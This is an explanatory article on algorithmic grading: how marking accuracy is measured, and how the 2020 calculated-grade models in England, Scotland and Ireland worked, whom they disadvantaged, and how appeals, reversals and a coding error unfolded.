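# Lessons from algorithmic grading controversies for AI that assesses people

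## What a grade claims and how its accuracy is measured

Algorithmic grading uses a formula or computer program to produce a grade or score that a teacher or examiner would otherwise decide. Schools, testing companies and governments have tried it since the 1960s to mark essays, work out results in a year without exams, identify pupils who may drop out and rate teachers. Some of these systems led to court cases and others to public reversals. The disputes are hard to follow without knowing how ordinary exam grades are decided and how often human markers get them right. People also use "accurate" to mean several different things, and a grading system can be accurate in most of these senses while giving most students the wrong grade.

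### Scoring work and predicting grades

A grade can be a score or a prediction. A score is based on the person's own work, such as an essay or a maths paper, while a prediction is based on data about the person and others like them, such as earlier results, a teacher's forecast or the school's record. If the student had written something different in the exam, a score might change but a prediction could not, because its calculation doesn't include exam answers.

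England normally grades students by scoring their exams. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams and announced that students would get the grade they would have been most likely to achieve had the exams gone ahead. The exam regulator, Ofqual, described the statistical model for calculating these grades in its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). The grades were therefore predictions, with no real results to check them against. Ofqual could test the model on 2019, when students had sat exams, but not on the students it was grading. A student who thought a calculated grade was wrong had no exam script to submit for re-marking.

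Essay-scoring software is harder to classify. The program processes the student's own essay, but its builders fit it to marks that people gave to earlier essays. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (2023), by Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at the testing organisation ETS, accordingly treats the automated score as a prediction of a human rating. The score's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how good the human ratings are.

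### From marks to grades

England's main school exams are GCSEs, which students mostly take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18. Four exam boards run them and pay examiners, most of them current or former teachers, to mark the papers against a mark scheme. The examiners know nothing about whose work they are reading, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026). Boards usually split each paper up so that one examiner marks many students' answers to the same question.

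A total of 60 marks may represent a higher standard this year than last, because this year's paper may be harder. Exam boards therefore wait until marking is nearly complete to set grade boundaries, the lowest marks that earn each grade. Ofqual's guide for teachers, *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025), describes two steps. The board first compares this year's candidates with earlier ones to work out where the boundaries might go. Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory* explains that this comparison typically uses candidates' results in national tests at the end of primary school for GCSEs, and their GCSE results for A levels. Senior examiners then compare scripts on and around each proposed boundary with scripts from the same boundary a year earlier, and recommend a final figure. An easier paper ends up with higher boundaries. This process is called standardisation, and it adjusts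 grades so that the same grade means the same standard across schools and years.

The proportion of students at each GCSE grade varies, according to Ofqual's guide, but people often think it is fixed by a quota. In August 2026 the education secretary, Lucy Powell, claimed that a third of pupils "can't" pass GCSE English and maths each year because of the way grading works, and a former chair of Ofqual called the claim untrue (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *Powell criticised for claims about GCSE grading*). For English language and maths, the exam boards also have evidence from a separate National Reference Test, which Ofqual uses to monitor national performance over time (Ofqual, 2026). Statistics about the whole group help to set the grade boundaries even in a normal year, but which side of a boundary a student lands on depends on that student's own marks.

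A board that issues a grade 5 is claiming that the student's answers earned a certain number of marks, and that this number represents the same standard as a 5 last year. Universities and employers usually also take the grade as a claim about what the student can do. That claim is less certain, because the same student might have done better or worse on a different set of questions.

### How often examiners give the "definitive" grade

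Even the claim about marks is uncertain, and Ofqual has measured how uncertain. While examiners mark on screen, the exam boards slip in answers that senior examiners have already marked. These "seeds" typically make up about 5% of the answers, and the examiner can't tell them from the rest. The senior examiners' mark counts as the "definitive" one. *Marking consistency metrics*, a study by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira that Ofqual presented in November 2018, collected 16.4 million marking records from the summer 2017 exams, nearly all of them from seeds.

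For each question, they took the gap between the examiner's mark and the definitive mark, and computed its mean and standard deviation (roughly, the typical scatter around the mean). The mean shows bias, or whether examiners are generous or harsh overall. The standard deviation shows random error, which raises one student's mark and lowers another's with no pattern. For a whole qualification, they added up the means, then separately added up the squares of the standard deviations and took the square root of the total. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so marks for a whole qualification are more consistent than marks for its separate papers.

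The last step turns marks into grades. Suppose that a grade spans ten marks and that examiners' totals follow a normal curve centred on the definitive total, with a standard deviation of four marks. A student in the middle of the grade then has a 79% chance of receiving it, compared with about 50% for a student on the boundary. If the grade spans twenty marks instead, the chance rises to 99% for the student in the middle but barely changes for the one on the boundary.

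Averaging these chances over all candidates gives the marking's exact accuracy, the share of candidates who receive the grade that the senior examiners' marks would produce. Rhead and colleagues found values from 0.96, for a mathematics qualification, down to 0.52, for one in English language and literature. Within-one-grade accuracy, the share of candidates whose grade is right or one grade off, was above 0.95 for every qualification.

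A candidate's chance of getting a defensible grade is higher than 0.52, because two good examiners can fairly differ over an essay and the boards record only one definitive mark. Other features of the method may make the marking look better than it is. An examiner who remembers a seed from earlier in the week will look more consistent than they are, and a board that chose seeds that were easy to mark would raise its own figures. Rhead and colleagues also measured only the marking, so their figures leave out the luck of which questions came up.

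Inaccurate grades are particularly harmful in GCSE English, because students who narrowly miss a grade 4, the standard pass, have to resit. FE Week's opinion piece *GCSE re-sits wrong grades drain students and resources* applies an exact accuracy of about 61% to 120,026 candidates who received a grade 3. It calculates that senior examiners would not have given 46,810 of those grades and that, if the errors split evenly, about 23,405 of the students should have passed. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* (2026) gives a higher figure. The FE Week estimate is rough, since it applies an average over all grades to a single grade. Some students with a 4 would also have got a 3 from a senior examiner. The two groups largely cancel out in the national pass rate, so neither is visible from the pass rate alone.

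### What reviews catch

A student who suspects a mistake can seek a review, but most students have to request it through their school. The mark can go up or down, and the board charges a fee if the grade stays the same. The reviewer looks for errors in the original marking rather than marking the paper afresh, and leaves the mark unchanged if there are none.

The boards awarded 6,526,780 GCSE, AS and A level grades in summer 2025 (an AS is a shorter qualification than an A level). According to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), schools challenged 301,980 of them, or 4.6%, and the boards changed 72,880, which is about 24% of the challenged grades and 1.1% of all grades. Students take many subjects, so the share of students affected is higher than the share of grades. Of those receiving GCSE results, 5.2% had at least one grade changed.

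Nearly all the grade changes were upward. Only about 250 grades went down, although three in ten of the GCSE marks that reviewers changed were reductions. This is probably because students whose grades were too high have no reason to ask for a review, while schools can pick out students who fell a mark or two short of a higher grade. The GCSE grade that schools challenged most was a 3, and since 2022 they have been able to see the marked scripts before deciding whether to challenge a grade. For these students, an extra mark or two raises the grade, but losing a mark usually doesn't change it.

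Sherwood (2025) points out in *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors* that the 1.1% would be the error rate only if every unchallenged grade were correct, and that reviewers changed 38.8% of the paper-level marks they looked at. He is right about the 1.1%, but the 38.8% can't be applied to unreviewed papers either, because schools choose which papers to send in. The seeds are better evidence. They aren't a random sample, but whether a student had narrowly missed a pass played no part in choosing them.

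A school that is still dissatisfied can appeal, but very few do. *Appeals for GCSE, AS, A level and Project qualifications* reports that schools appealed 2,170 grades in the 2024 to 2025 academic year and the boards changed 720 of them.

### Ten students

A small invented class shows how far the measures can drift apart.

| Student | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
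| Deserved | A | A | B | B | B | C | C | C | D | D |
| Received | A | B | A | B | C | B | C | D | C | D |

Both rows contain two As, three Bs, three Cs and two Ds, so the distribution is exactly right. This is aggregate correctness, which means being right about a group's distribution or average, whether or not each member's result is right. Three students got one grade too high and three got one grade too low, so there is no bias, and every grade is within one grade of the right one. But six of the ten students have the wrong grade, so the exact accuracy is 40%.

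Within-one-grade accuracy is a weak test on a scale this short. If the ten students drew the same ten grades out of a hat, on average 68% would be within one grade of what they deserved, and 26% would get exactly the grade they deserved.

Quadratic weighted kappa, the most widely used statistic for judging essay-scoring software, corrects for that sort of luck. It compares the disagreement between two markers with the disagreement to expect if each had handed out the same set of grades at random:

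κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of students who got grade i from the first marker and grade j from the second. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. It equals the number of i grades the first marker gave, times the number of j grades the second gave, divided by the number of students. The weight is the square of the difference between the two grades, so a two-grade disagreement counts four times as much as a one-grade disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

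In the class of ten, A counts as 4, B as 3, C as 2 and D as 1. The six errors are one grade each, so their squared gaps add up to 6, which is the top of the fraction. The bottom comes from pairing every deserved grade with every received grade. The squared gaps of those 100 pairs add up to 210, and dividing by the ten students gives 21. Kappa is therefore 1 − 6/21 = 0.71.

That is good enough by a common standard. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) set out criteria that testing programmes later used widely. Casabianca and colleagues recount that, based on that paper, practitioners commonly accept a kappa or a correlation of 0.70 between machine and human, because the scoring model then accounts for about half the variance in the scores (0.7 squared is 0.49). The criteria also require that agreement between machine and human be less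 than 0.10 below agreement between two humans, and that the average scores differ by less than 0.15 of a standard deviation. The ten grades also meet the criterion for averages, since the difference is zero.

Another marker gives all three B students a C and grades everyone else correctly. The distribution is badly off, with no Bs, and the marking is harsh on average, but only three students have the wrong grade, and kappa is 0.86. A system can therefore be less accurate than another in the distribution and average of its grades and still grade more students correctly.

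Kappa also depends partly on the distribution of scores. Casabianca and colleagues note that it is maximised by resetting the mean and spread of the machine's scores to match the human ones, so a developer can raise kappa somewhat without making the program any better at telling essays apart. They explore another statistic, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, which is the share of the squared error removed by using the machine's scores instead of giving everyone the average. One test question they found had a kappa of 0.86 but a reduction of only 0.25. For the class of ten, taking the deserved grades as the truth, the mean squared error is 0.6, against 1.05 from giving everyone the midpoint between B and C. The reduction is 1 − 0.6/1.05, or 0.43, which sounds much less reassuring than 0.71.

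Bias and random error need different remedies. In 2020, most of the English teachers whom Ofqual interviewed had forecast how their students would do on a good day. If every teacher had been equally optimistic, a single correction would have removed the bias. Random error can't be subtracted that way, because nobody knows which grades are too high. An average bias of zero can also hide grades that are too generous to one group of students and too harsh to another, so it is useful to compute bias for each group.

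All these statistics take somebody's marks as the truth. Joanna Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, stresses that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that a mark reflects what the exam is supposed to test. Accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the people who receive a grade will accept it. England has for years tolerated human marking that, in one English qualification, gave barely half the candidates the definitive grade. So any system that grades people raises three separate questions: whether it is right about the individual, whether the individual can challenge it, and whether the people affected accept it.

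## England 2020: how the model calculated grades

In a direction of 31 March 2020, the education secretary asked Ofqual for calculated grades that would estimate each student's result, maintain standards as far as possible, and keep the spread of grades similar to previous years. In a normal year, some students do worse than their teachers expect, and nobody can predict which ones. To match earlier results, Ofqual would have to lower some students' grades without knowing who would have done worse than expected.

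### What schools sent in

Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, describes the two judgements that schools sent to the exam boards in early June for every student in every subject. The centre assessment grade was the grade the school thought the student would most likely have achieved in the exam. The rank order listed the school's students in the subject from strongest to weakest. Schools ranked students within each grade, and the boards combined these lists into one, so a student with a proposed B always ranked above a student with a proposed C.

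Teachers could draw on evidence such as mock exams and coursework. At least two teachers had to sign off the judgements, and the head of the school had to declare them correct. Ofqual told schools not to reveal the grades or rankings to students or parents, so that nobody could pressure the teachers. Schools had closed to most students in March, and Ofqual had no opportunity to train teachers to a common standard first.

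The proposed grades were far higher than usual. If the boards had issued them unchanged, A* grades would have risen from 7.7% of A level grades in 2019 to 13.9%, and grades of A or better from 25.2% to 37.7%. The share at A or better had changed by only one percentage point between 2018 and 2019. The grades were high partly because teachers forecast how students would do on a good day, but grades can come out too high even when every forecast is sensible. If three students each have a two-in-three chance of a B and would otherwise get a C, the best guess for each is a B, but on average one of them will get a C. Teachers had also overestimated grades in ordinary years. Of the 332,300 students with estimated grades in GCSE English in 2011, teachers predicted a C or better for 77.2%, but only 65.2% got one.

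Some schools had been more optimistic than others in their grades. Lowering every school's grades by the same amount would have brought the national figures down, but students at the most generous schools would have kept much of their advantage, and students at cautious schools would have lost grades they deserved. Ofqual's main argument for standardisation was that it would remove such differences between schools.

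Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of their students much more than the grades they estimated. In the research it reviewed, about half of teachers' estimates were right, a third were too high and a sixth too low, while the correlation between estimates and results was between 0.76 and 0.85. Ofqual concluded that teachers could rank the students in their own classes with high accuracy. That may be too optimistic, because if the studies pooled students from many schools, part of the correlation comes from differences between schools. The correlation would then be weaker evidence that a teacher can correctly rank 30 students in one class.

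### Why Ofqual chose this model

Besides the uniform reduction, Ofqual ruled out predicting each student's grade from their own earlier results. Correlations between GCSE and A level results run from 0.57 to 0.71, which is useful for predicting the results of groups but leaves a lot of error for individuals. Using such predictions would also have meant overriding the teachers' rankings, and Ofqual thought the method might be seen as similar to profiling. As a middle course, it predicted how many of each grade a school would get in each subject, then assigned those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

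Ofqual and the exam boards tested eleven ways of doing this. Five used regression to predict students' marks from their earlier results, and three used it to predict the probability of each grade. All eight then combined these predictions into a set of grades for the school. The other three were versions of Direct Centre Performance, which starts from the grades the school's students got in recent years and adjusts them if the 2020 students had stronger or weaker earlier results.

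The testers used each model to predict the 2019 grades from earlier years' data and counted how often it gave a student exactly the right grade. They began with four A levels (biology, French, drama and religious studies) and four GCSEs (English language, mathematics, history and music). The three Direct Centre Performance versions did well throughout, though one model of each regression type came close. Nobody had ranked the 2019 students in advance, so the testers used the order of their real exam marks and couldn't measure how a teacher's ranking mistakes would affect any of the models' results.

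Direct Centre Performance was also more practical. Four exam boards had to apply the same method to up to 157 qualifications in time for results in August. A regression model has to be fitted separately for each subject, and one of the eleven models failed to produce a stable solution for the GCSEs. Direct Centre Performance needed only tables and arithmetic, and Ofqual considered it easier to explain. Two versions of it reached the final comparison. The rejected version put less weight on past results when a school had fewer entries, and its errors were more closely related to the make-up of the school, such as the share of girls or of pupils with special educational needs.

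All eleven models predicted a school's results mainly from past data. Ofqual had already consulted on whether to start from the schools' proposed grades and change them only where the statistics gave good reason. Ofqual preferred to give the statistics more weight, and 54% of respondents agreed. It also pointed out that nobody could test a method built on the proposed grades, because there were no comparable grades from earlier years. This was a real difficulty, but it also meant the tests could not show whether ignoring those grades made the results better or worse.

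### The formula

For each grade, the model predicts the share of a school's students who will get that grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p)

- c is the share of the school's past students in the subject who got that grade or better. For A levels, Ofqual used three years of results.
- p is the share of those past students who would have got it if the school had done exactly as well as schools nationally do with similar students.
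- q is the same national expectation for this year's students.
- r is the share of students whose earlier results are on record, worked out separately for past and current students. The model uses the lower of the two.

The difference q − p shows how much better or worse this year's group should do than earlier groups. If few students have earlier results on record, r is small and the adjustment shrinks. If none do, the school gets its past distribution.

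The boards worked out p and q for an A level by sorting students into ten bands by their average GCSE grade and looking up how students in each band had done nationally in the subject. In Ofqual's worked example, 78.6% of students in the top band had got an A or better, compared with 44.8% in the second band, 6.7% in the fifth and 1.1% in the lowest. The example school has 35 students this year, 31 of them with GCSE results on record. Four are in the top band and contribute 3.1 expected grades of A or better (4 × 0.786), and four in the second band contribute another 1.8. The total for all 31 is about 7.0, so q is 22.5%.

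Of the school's 89 past students, 17 got an A or better, so c is 19.1%. The national expectation for them, p, was 18.8%. The lower match rate is this year's 31 out of 35, or 0.89. The prediction is therefore 19.1 + 0.89 × (22.5 − 18.8), or about 22.4%. That is 7.8 students out of 35, which rounds to eight.

The same calculation for every grade gives the school's full set of results:

| Grade or better | c (%) | p (%) | q (%) | P (%) | Students at this grade or better | Ranks that get the grade |
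|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 3 | 1–3 |
| A | 19.1 | 18.8 | 22.5 | 22.4 | 8 | 4–8 |
| B | 42.7 | 38.3 | 43.7 | 47.5 | 17 | 9–17 |
| C | 74.2 | 62.6 | 68.1 | 79.1 | 28 | 18–28 |
| D | 88.8 | 84.1 | 88.0 | 92.3 | 32 | 29–32 |
| E | 95.5 | 95.9 | 97.5 | 96.9 | 34 | 33–34 |

The figures in the table differ slightly from Ofqual's because the interim report is inconsistent about this example. For grade A, the report first gives c as 19.1% and q as 22.5%, but its final sum uses 19.7% and 22.2% to get 22.7%. Recalculating from the student numbers confirms the first pair. The report also gives the number of past students as 89 in one table and 91 in another. Neither inconsistency changes anyone's grade, since 22.4% and 22.7% of 35 both round to eight students, and r is 31/35 either way.

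The student in 35th place gets a U (ungraded, or fail). The teacher may have proposed a C, but the formula does not use proposed grades. *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), a one-page diagram by the exam board Pearson, lists these proposals, called centre assessment grades, among the model's five inputs, but none of its four steps mentions them. In a class of this size, the proposed grades affected the result only by helping to determine the rank order.

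### What the formula could not see

The lowest-ranked student gets a U at this stage whenever the predicted share of Us comes to more than half a student. FFT Education Datalab (2020), an education research group, worked through the results of a real A level class of 27 at a school where nobody had got a U in the subject in the previous three years. The model predicted that 2.30% of the class would get a U, which is 0.6 of a student, so one student got a U.

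The school could not check why, because its report from the exam board gave the size of the adjustment but not the GCSE data or national tables behind it. The results were hard to reconstruct. For A* grades, the prediction was 5.71%, or 1.5 pupils, which rounds to two under Ofqual's published rule, but FFT Education Datalab counted only one. The national step described below might explain the difference, but the school's report did not show that step separately.

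The adjustment doesn't generally lower grades at schools that regularly get better results than their students' earlier grades would suggest, although FFT Education Datalab also argued that it would. If a school's intake hasn't changed, q equals p and the prediction is c, which already reflects those better results. In Ofqual's example, 74.2% of past students had got a C or better, against a national expectation of 62.6%. The model predicted 79.1% for current students, against an expectation of 68.1%, so the school kept nearly all of its lead.

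The formula can still go wrong when the intake does change, because it uses national results to set the size of the adjustment. If a school that is unusually good at getting weaker students through takes more of them, the formula predicts more failures, based on how such students typically do nationally, even if hardly any of the school's weaker students have ever failed. Something like this may have happened to the class of 27.

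An exceptional student at a school with a modest record was also at risk. Suppose nobody at a school has ever got an A* in a subject, and this year's class of 20 matches earlier ones except that a student from the top GCSE band has replaced one from the fifth. At the national rates in Ofqual's example, that raises the predicted share of A* grades from zero to about 1.8%. Each student is 5% of the class, so the prediction would have to reach 2.5% to round up to one A*. The formula would therefore give the new student an A, even if they were first in the rank order.

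The model made no allowance for schools that were improving. Ofqual had found that only 0.8% of schools and colleges improved their GCSE results by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016, and it judged past trends too unreliable to project forward. That was reasonable for most schools, but it meant that students at the few improving schools got no credit for the improvement.

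### The national cut-scores

The grades from the formula were provisional because their national totals would not exactly match the distribution Ofqual expected for each subject. To choose which students to move up or down, the exam boards gave every student an artificial mark on a scale with 100 marks for each grade. At A level, an E began at 100, an A at 500 and an A* at 600.

The mark depended on the student's rank and the school's predictions:

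mark = 100 × [k + (Pₖ − (rank − 0.5)/n) / (Pₖ − Pₖ₊₁)]

Here k is the number of the provisional grade, from 0 for a U to 6 for an A*, and n is the number of students in the class. Pₖ is the predicted share of students at that grade or better, and Pₖ₊₁ is the share at the next grade up or better. The fraction spreads students with the same grade across that grade's 100 marks. In the example school, the student in eighth place has the lowest A, with a mark of about 507, and the student in ninth place has the top B, with about 492.

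The boards then pooled the marks of all students in the country with earlier results on record, and moved the cut-score for each grade until the national share of students getting that grade matched the expected share. If the cut-score for an A rose from 500 to 510, the student in eighth place would drop to a B. If it fell to 490, the student in ninth place would get an A. Either grade would change without any new information about the student. Some places in the ranking were more exposed to these shifts than others. The student in 17th place, with the last B, has a mark of 401 and would lose the grade if the cut-score rose by two marks. The student in 35th place has a mark of about 46 and would get an E only if the cut-score for that grade fell by more than half a grade.

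Ofqual made the national expectations slightly generous. It based them on past grades after reviews and appeals, where most grade changes are increases, and it left out past students who had missed some of their exams.

### Small classes

Past results are a poor basis for predicting the grades of a class of three, because one unusual student changes the results by a third. In a technical note for Ofqual, the consultant Mike Cresswell asked when a class is too small to say with 95% confidence that a gap between the school's grades and the model's reflects the school's bias rather than ordinary variation from year to year. Ofqual decided to keep the school's grades for very small classes.

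The model measured class size as the harmonic mean of the number of students this year and the total number in the past data (2 / (1/current + 1/past)). This average stays close to the smaller number, so the figure for a class of three is always below six, however many students the school had before. The exam boards used the school's proposed grades when the figure was below 5 and the model alone when it was above 15. Between those values, they mixed the two grade distributions, with the weight on the school's grades falling steadily from 100% at 5 to zero at 15.

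The thresholds of 5 and 15 apply to the harmonic mean of the numbers of current and past students, not to class size. An A level class that stays the same size every year has three times as many past students as current ones, so its harmonic mean is one and a half times the class size. A steady class of three or fewer therefore received the school's proposed grades, while those grades had no weight in a steady class of ten or more. A steady class of six has a harmonic mean of 9, which puts 60% of the weight on the school's grades. If the teacher proposed an A for three of the six and the model predicted that 20% would get one, the weighted average would be 38%, and two students would get an A. A school with no past results in the subject had a harmonic mean of zero, so it kept its proposed grades however many students it entered.

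Ofqual considered a smoother rule that would have given the school's grades some weight in every class. For the example school of 35, the weight would have been about 11%. Ofqual rejected this rule because it wanted the results of larger classes to depend only on the statistics.

The rule was bound to raise results in small classes, since most schools had submitted optimistic grades. Ofqual could have kept the national totals in line by marking larger classes down further, but this would have penalised their students for other schools' generosity. It let the totals rise instead. Students in larger classes avoided an extra reduction, but they still had to compete for university places against students who had kept their generous grades.

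The thresholds of 5 and 15 were a compromise. Using 2019 data, Ofqual simulated what would happen if schools proposed one grade too high for 30% of their students. With these thresholds, the share of A level grades at A or better would rise by 0.89 percentage points. Thresholds of 1 and 10 would have cut the rise to 0.43 points, but would have meant applying the statistics to even smaller classes. GCSE results were much less affected, because GCSE classes are usually larger.

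Some subjects benefited far more than others. In A level music, 69% of schools had classes small enough for the schools' own grades to stand in full, compared with 9% in mathematics. Among students with earlier results on record, the share getting an A or better was 17.5 percentage points above the national expectation in music and 0.4 points above it in mathematics.

Results followed a similar pattern by type of school. Between 2019 and 2020, the share of A level grades at A or better rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent (fee-paying) schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges, which often teach large groups. Class size is probably not the whole explanation, because results by type of school also shift in ordinary years. But if two equally optimistic teachers proposed the same grades for equally good students, the students in a class of three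 would keep those grades, while students in a class of 30 might not.

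## Scotland, Ireland and the International Baccalaureate in 2020

England's model used teachers' rankings of their students but not the grades they proposed, except in smaller classes. Scotland and Ireland also cancelled their exams, but started from teachers' estimates and adjusted them. The International Baccalaureate (IB), a school-leaving diploma taken in about 150 countries, could also use coursework. All three systems had to change grades after issuing them.

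### Scotland's limits on schools

The Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA) awards National 5s (usually taken at 15 or 16), Highers (the main qualification for university entrance) and Advanced Highers. In 2020 it asked schools and colleges to place each student in one of 19 bands, several to a grade, and to rank the students within each band.

According to SQA's *2020 National Qualifications and Awards Results* (2020), SQA received 511,070 estimates on 29 May, and they were generous. Schools expected 88.8% of Higher entries to pass (A to C), compared with a pass rate of 74.8% in 2019. Teachers' estimates were often wrong in ordinary years as well. In 2019, only 44% of their estimates for Highers were exactly right.

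After the results came out, the Scottish Government commissioned an independent review of the process. Priestley, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Review of National Qualifications Experience 2020*, describe how SQA adjusted the estimates. For each grade in each course, it worked out a range of results that it would accept from each school:

1. SQA ranked schools by the share of their entries that got the grade in each year from 2016 to 2019.
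2. It cut the rankings into 20 bands and calculated a typical percentage for each band.
3. It set the school's range from two bands below its worst year to two bands above its best.

SQA also set national limits for each course, and the estimates exceeded the upper limit for passes in 99 of the 129 courses. A computer program then searched for changes that would satisfy both the school and national limits, keep every school's rank order and move as few students as possible. SQA left the estimates unchanged for schools with no past results in a course and for classes of five or fewer.

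The Scottish method was gentler than the English formula, because it let an estimate stand if it was only somewhat better than the school's record. SQA accepted 73.8% of the estimates. It lowered 124,564 grades, or 24.4% of the total, and raised 9,198. Nearly all the changes were by one grade, but 45,454 entries went from a pass to a D or no award. Even so, the pass rate for Highers was 78.9%, about four percentage points higher than in 2019.

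### Who lost grades in Scotland

Schools in deprived areas lost more of their estimated grades than schools in affluent areas. Priestley and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in how predictable students are. Research on A levels has found that teachers are more likely to overestimate lower-attaining students, and schools in deprived areas have more of them. These schools also had lower past results, so SQA's limits left less room for an unusually strong student or an improving school. The 100% ceiling on pass rates probably contributed too, because a school where 95% of students usually pass can't overestimate its pass rate by more than five percentage points, while a school where 65% pass can overestimate by up to 35.

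SQA replied that pass rates in the most deprived areas were higher than in 2019, and that the gap with the least deprived areas had narrowed. Both sides were right, because SQA compared the results with the previous year's, while its critics compared them with teachers' estimates. Neither comparison shows how many students lost a grade they would have earned in an exam. Priestley and colleagues thought the attainment gap was the wrong focus because it hid the downgrading of strong students from poorer backgrounds. They quote a government email, sent two days after results day, that said the education secretary wanted "lots of digging in the stats" to show that students from deprived backgrounds had not lost out.

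Students could also lose a grade because of their classmates' estimates. Suppose the limits allow a class of 20 at most four As, six Bs and six Cs, and the teacher estimates seven As, five Bs, five Cs and three Ds. Only the As are over the limit. But moving three students from A to B makes eight Bs, so the two lowest Bs become Cs. That makes seven Cs, so the lowest C becomes a D, and that student no longer passes because the teacher estimated too many As.

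The real effect could be larger, because SQA moved whole bands of students at a time. In the local authority data that Priestley and colleagues saw, more students dropped from B to C than from A to B, and still more dropped from C to D. In Tes' *SQA results day 2020* (2020), the statistician Guy Nason made the related objection that SQA's process, unlike a national exam, could change a student's grade because of what other students and teachers at the same school had done.

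Head teachers also reported courses in which their school got worse results than in any of the previous four years. Priestley and colleagues suspect this happened because each range extended below the school's worst year, so the program could lower an overestimated class's results into that part of the range. They couldn't test the idea without SQA's code and data. If they are right, SQA could have avoided the problem by not letting the program lower a school's results below its historical average.

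### Scottish appeals and the reversal

SQA relied on appeals to correct mistakes in individual students' grades. A school could request a free review and send in evidence of the student's work, and SQA fast-tracked reviews for students whose university offers depended on the result. Students could not request a review themselves.

Appeals normally deal with a small number of unusual cases. In 2020 there would have been tens of thousands, and Priestley and colleagues argue that appeals were really the last stage of the grading process. SQA did not make this clear enough. It also waited until results day to publish its full method, although a Scottish Parliament committee had asked for more detail earlier. A successful appeal might have corrected the grade, but the student would still have gone through a stressful process and might have missed a university place.

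SQA could have caught some mistakes before results day. In the spring it said it would consider discussing unusual estimates with schools or local authorities, but it dropped the idea when it saw how high the estimates were. The directors of education offered to have all 32 local authorities check a first draft of the grades, and SQA declined because it thought this might be unfair. That concern had some basis, since nearly 100 of the 467 schools and colleges were outside local authority control. Priestley and colleagues accept that SQA could not have talked to every school, but think it could have talked to the authorities. Their criticism seems fair, since one director told the review that analysing a whole authority's results took only an hour and forty minutes.

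SQA issued the results on 4 August. On 11 August, John Swinney, the deputy first minister and education secretary, directed it to award the schools' estimates instead, as SQA's *Information 2020* (2020) records. Students whose grades the adjustment had raised kept the higher grade. These changes raised the pass rate for Highers to about 89%.

The reversal created a new problem for students whose schools had underestimated them. Appeals could no longer question a teacher's academic judgement, so a student needed to show discrimination or an administrative error. The school still had to submit the appeal, which could mean accepting that it had discriminated against its own student. Schools typically reported three or four such cases each, and Priestley and colleagues saw significant evidence of damage to relations with parents. Tes reported that SQA told Priestley's team it did not regret its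 approach to adjusting grades, but did regret that the appeals were never completed.

### Ireland removes school history

Irish students compete for college places with their results in the Leaving Certificate. In 2020, schools estimated a percentage mark for each student in each subject and ranked the students in each class. Marks, unlike ranks, show how far ahead the top student is. The Irish model could therefore give a high grade to an exceptional student at a school with a modest record, which the English formula often could not.

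The Department of Education's *Leaving Certificate 2020* (2020) lists the data in the original design. Besides the schools' marks and rankings, the model was going to use:

- the 2020 students' results in the Junior Cycle exams, which they had taken about two or three years earlier, combined for each group;
- each school's Leaving Certificate results from 2017 to 2019;
- national results from those years, linked to the same students' earlier Junior Cycle results;
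- the past national distribution of grades in each subject.

Kelly's *A tale of two algorithms* (2021) describes the British and Irish governments as starting with similar approaches and then diverging. England issued its A level grades in mid-August and abandoned the calculated ones within days, while Irish results were not due until 7 September. On 1 September the Irish government agreed to remove schools' past results from the model and rely less on past national distributions. The education minister, Norma Foley, wanted to avoid the accusations of a "post-code lottery" that had followed the results elsewhere. Well before the English results, she had serious misgivings about using schools' past results, according to The Irish Times' *High Court judge dismisses lead challenge over Leaving Cert calculated grades process*.

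The government also dropped a "mapping tool" that would have brought national results into line with earlier years. *High Court*, Flood's summary of the later court case, reports that the tool would have lowered about 58% of grades. The final model gave most weight to the schools' marks and adjusted them using the group's Junior Cycle results and, to a limited extent, national data.

Ireland left 79.2% of grades as schools had estimated them and lowered 16.9%, according to the Department of Education's *Minister Foley congratulates over 60,000 students who will receive Leaving Certificate results* (2020). Schools serving disadvantaged areas had a lower share of grades reduced than other schools, the opposite of what happened in Scotland. Ireland lowered fewer grades partly because the government was willing to let results rise, so these figures don't show that the Irish grades were more accurate.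 In a normal year, 5.8% of grades were H1s, the highest grade at Higher Level, the most demanding version of the exam. In 2020, schools estimated 13.8%, and the final figure was over 9%.

The share of grades lowered also understates how much the model changed. Based on figures in The Journal's *One in five Higher Level grades reduced* (2020), the model lowered about 63% of marks at Higher Level but only 20% of grades. Most grades cover ten marks, so many students lost a few marks without crossing a boundary. Teachers tended to choose marks near grade boundaries. The model smoothed out these clusters across each school, but a small adjustment could still lower some students' grades.

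### What Irish students could challenge

Irish students could appeal for free without going through their school, but only over errors in handling their data. They could not dispute the school's estimate or the design of the model. Newstalk reported in August that the Labour Party's education spokesman, Aodhán Ó Ríordáin, had complained that students could appeal "the mechanics rather than the grade".

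Students who disagreed with their grade could sit the postponed exams in November and keep the better result. Unlike a data check, this let them replace a prediction with a score for their own work. But exam results were not due until February 2021 at the earliest, too late to start college that academic year.

The department also showed students much of their own data. From 14 September they could see both the mark their school had estimated and the mark the model had calculated. They could see their class rank from 28 September, after applications for appeals had closed, but they could not have appealed against the rank.

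### The coding errors

On 30 September, more than three weeks after results day, the department announced it had found two errors in the program. The model was supposed to measure a class's strength from its students' Junior Cycle results in Irish, English and maths, plus each student's best two other subjects. One line of code, written by the contractor Polymetrika International, picked the weakest two instead. The program also included Civic, Social and Political Education, which the design left out.

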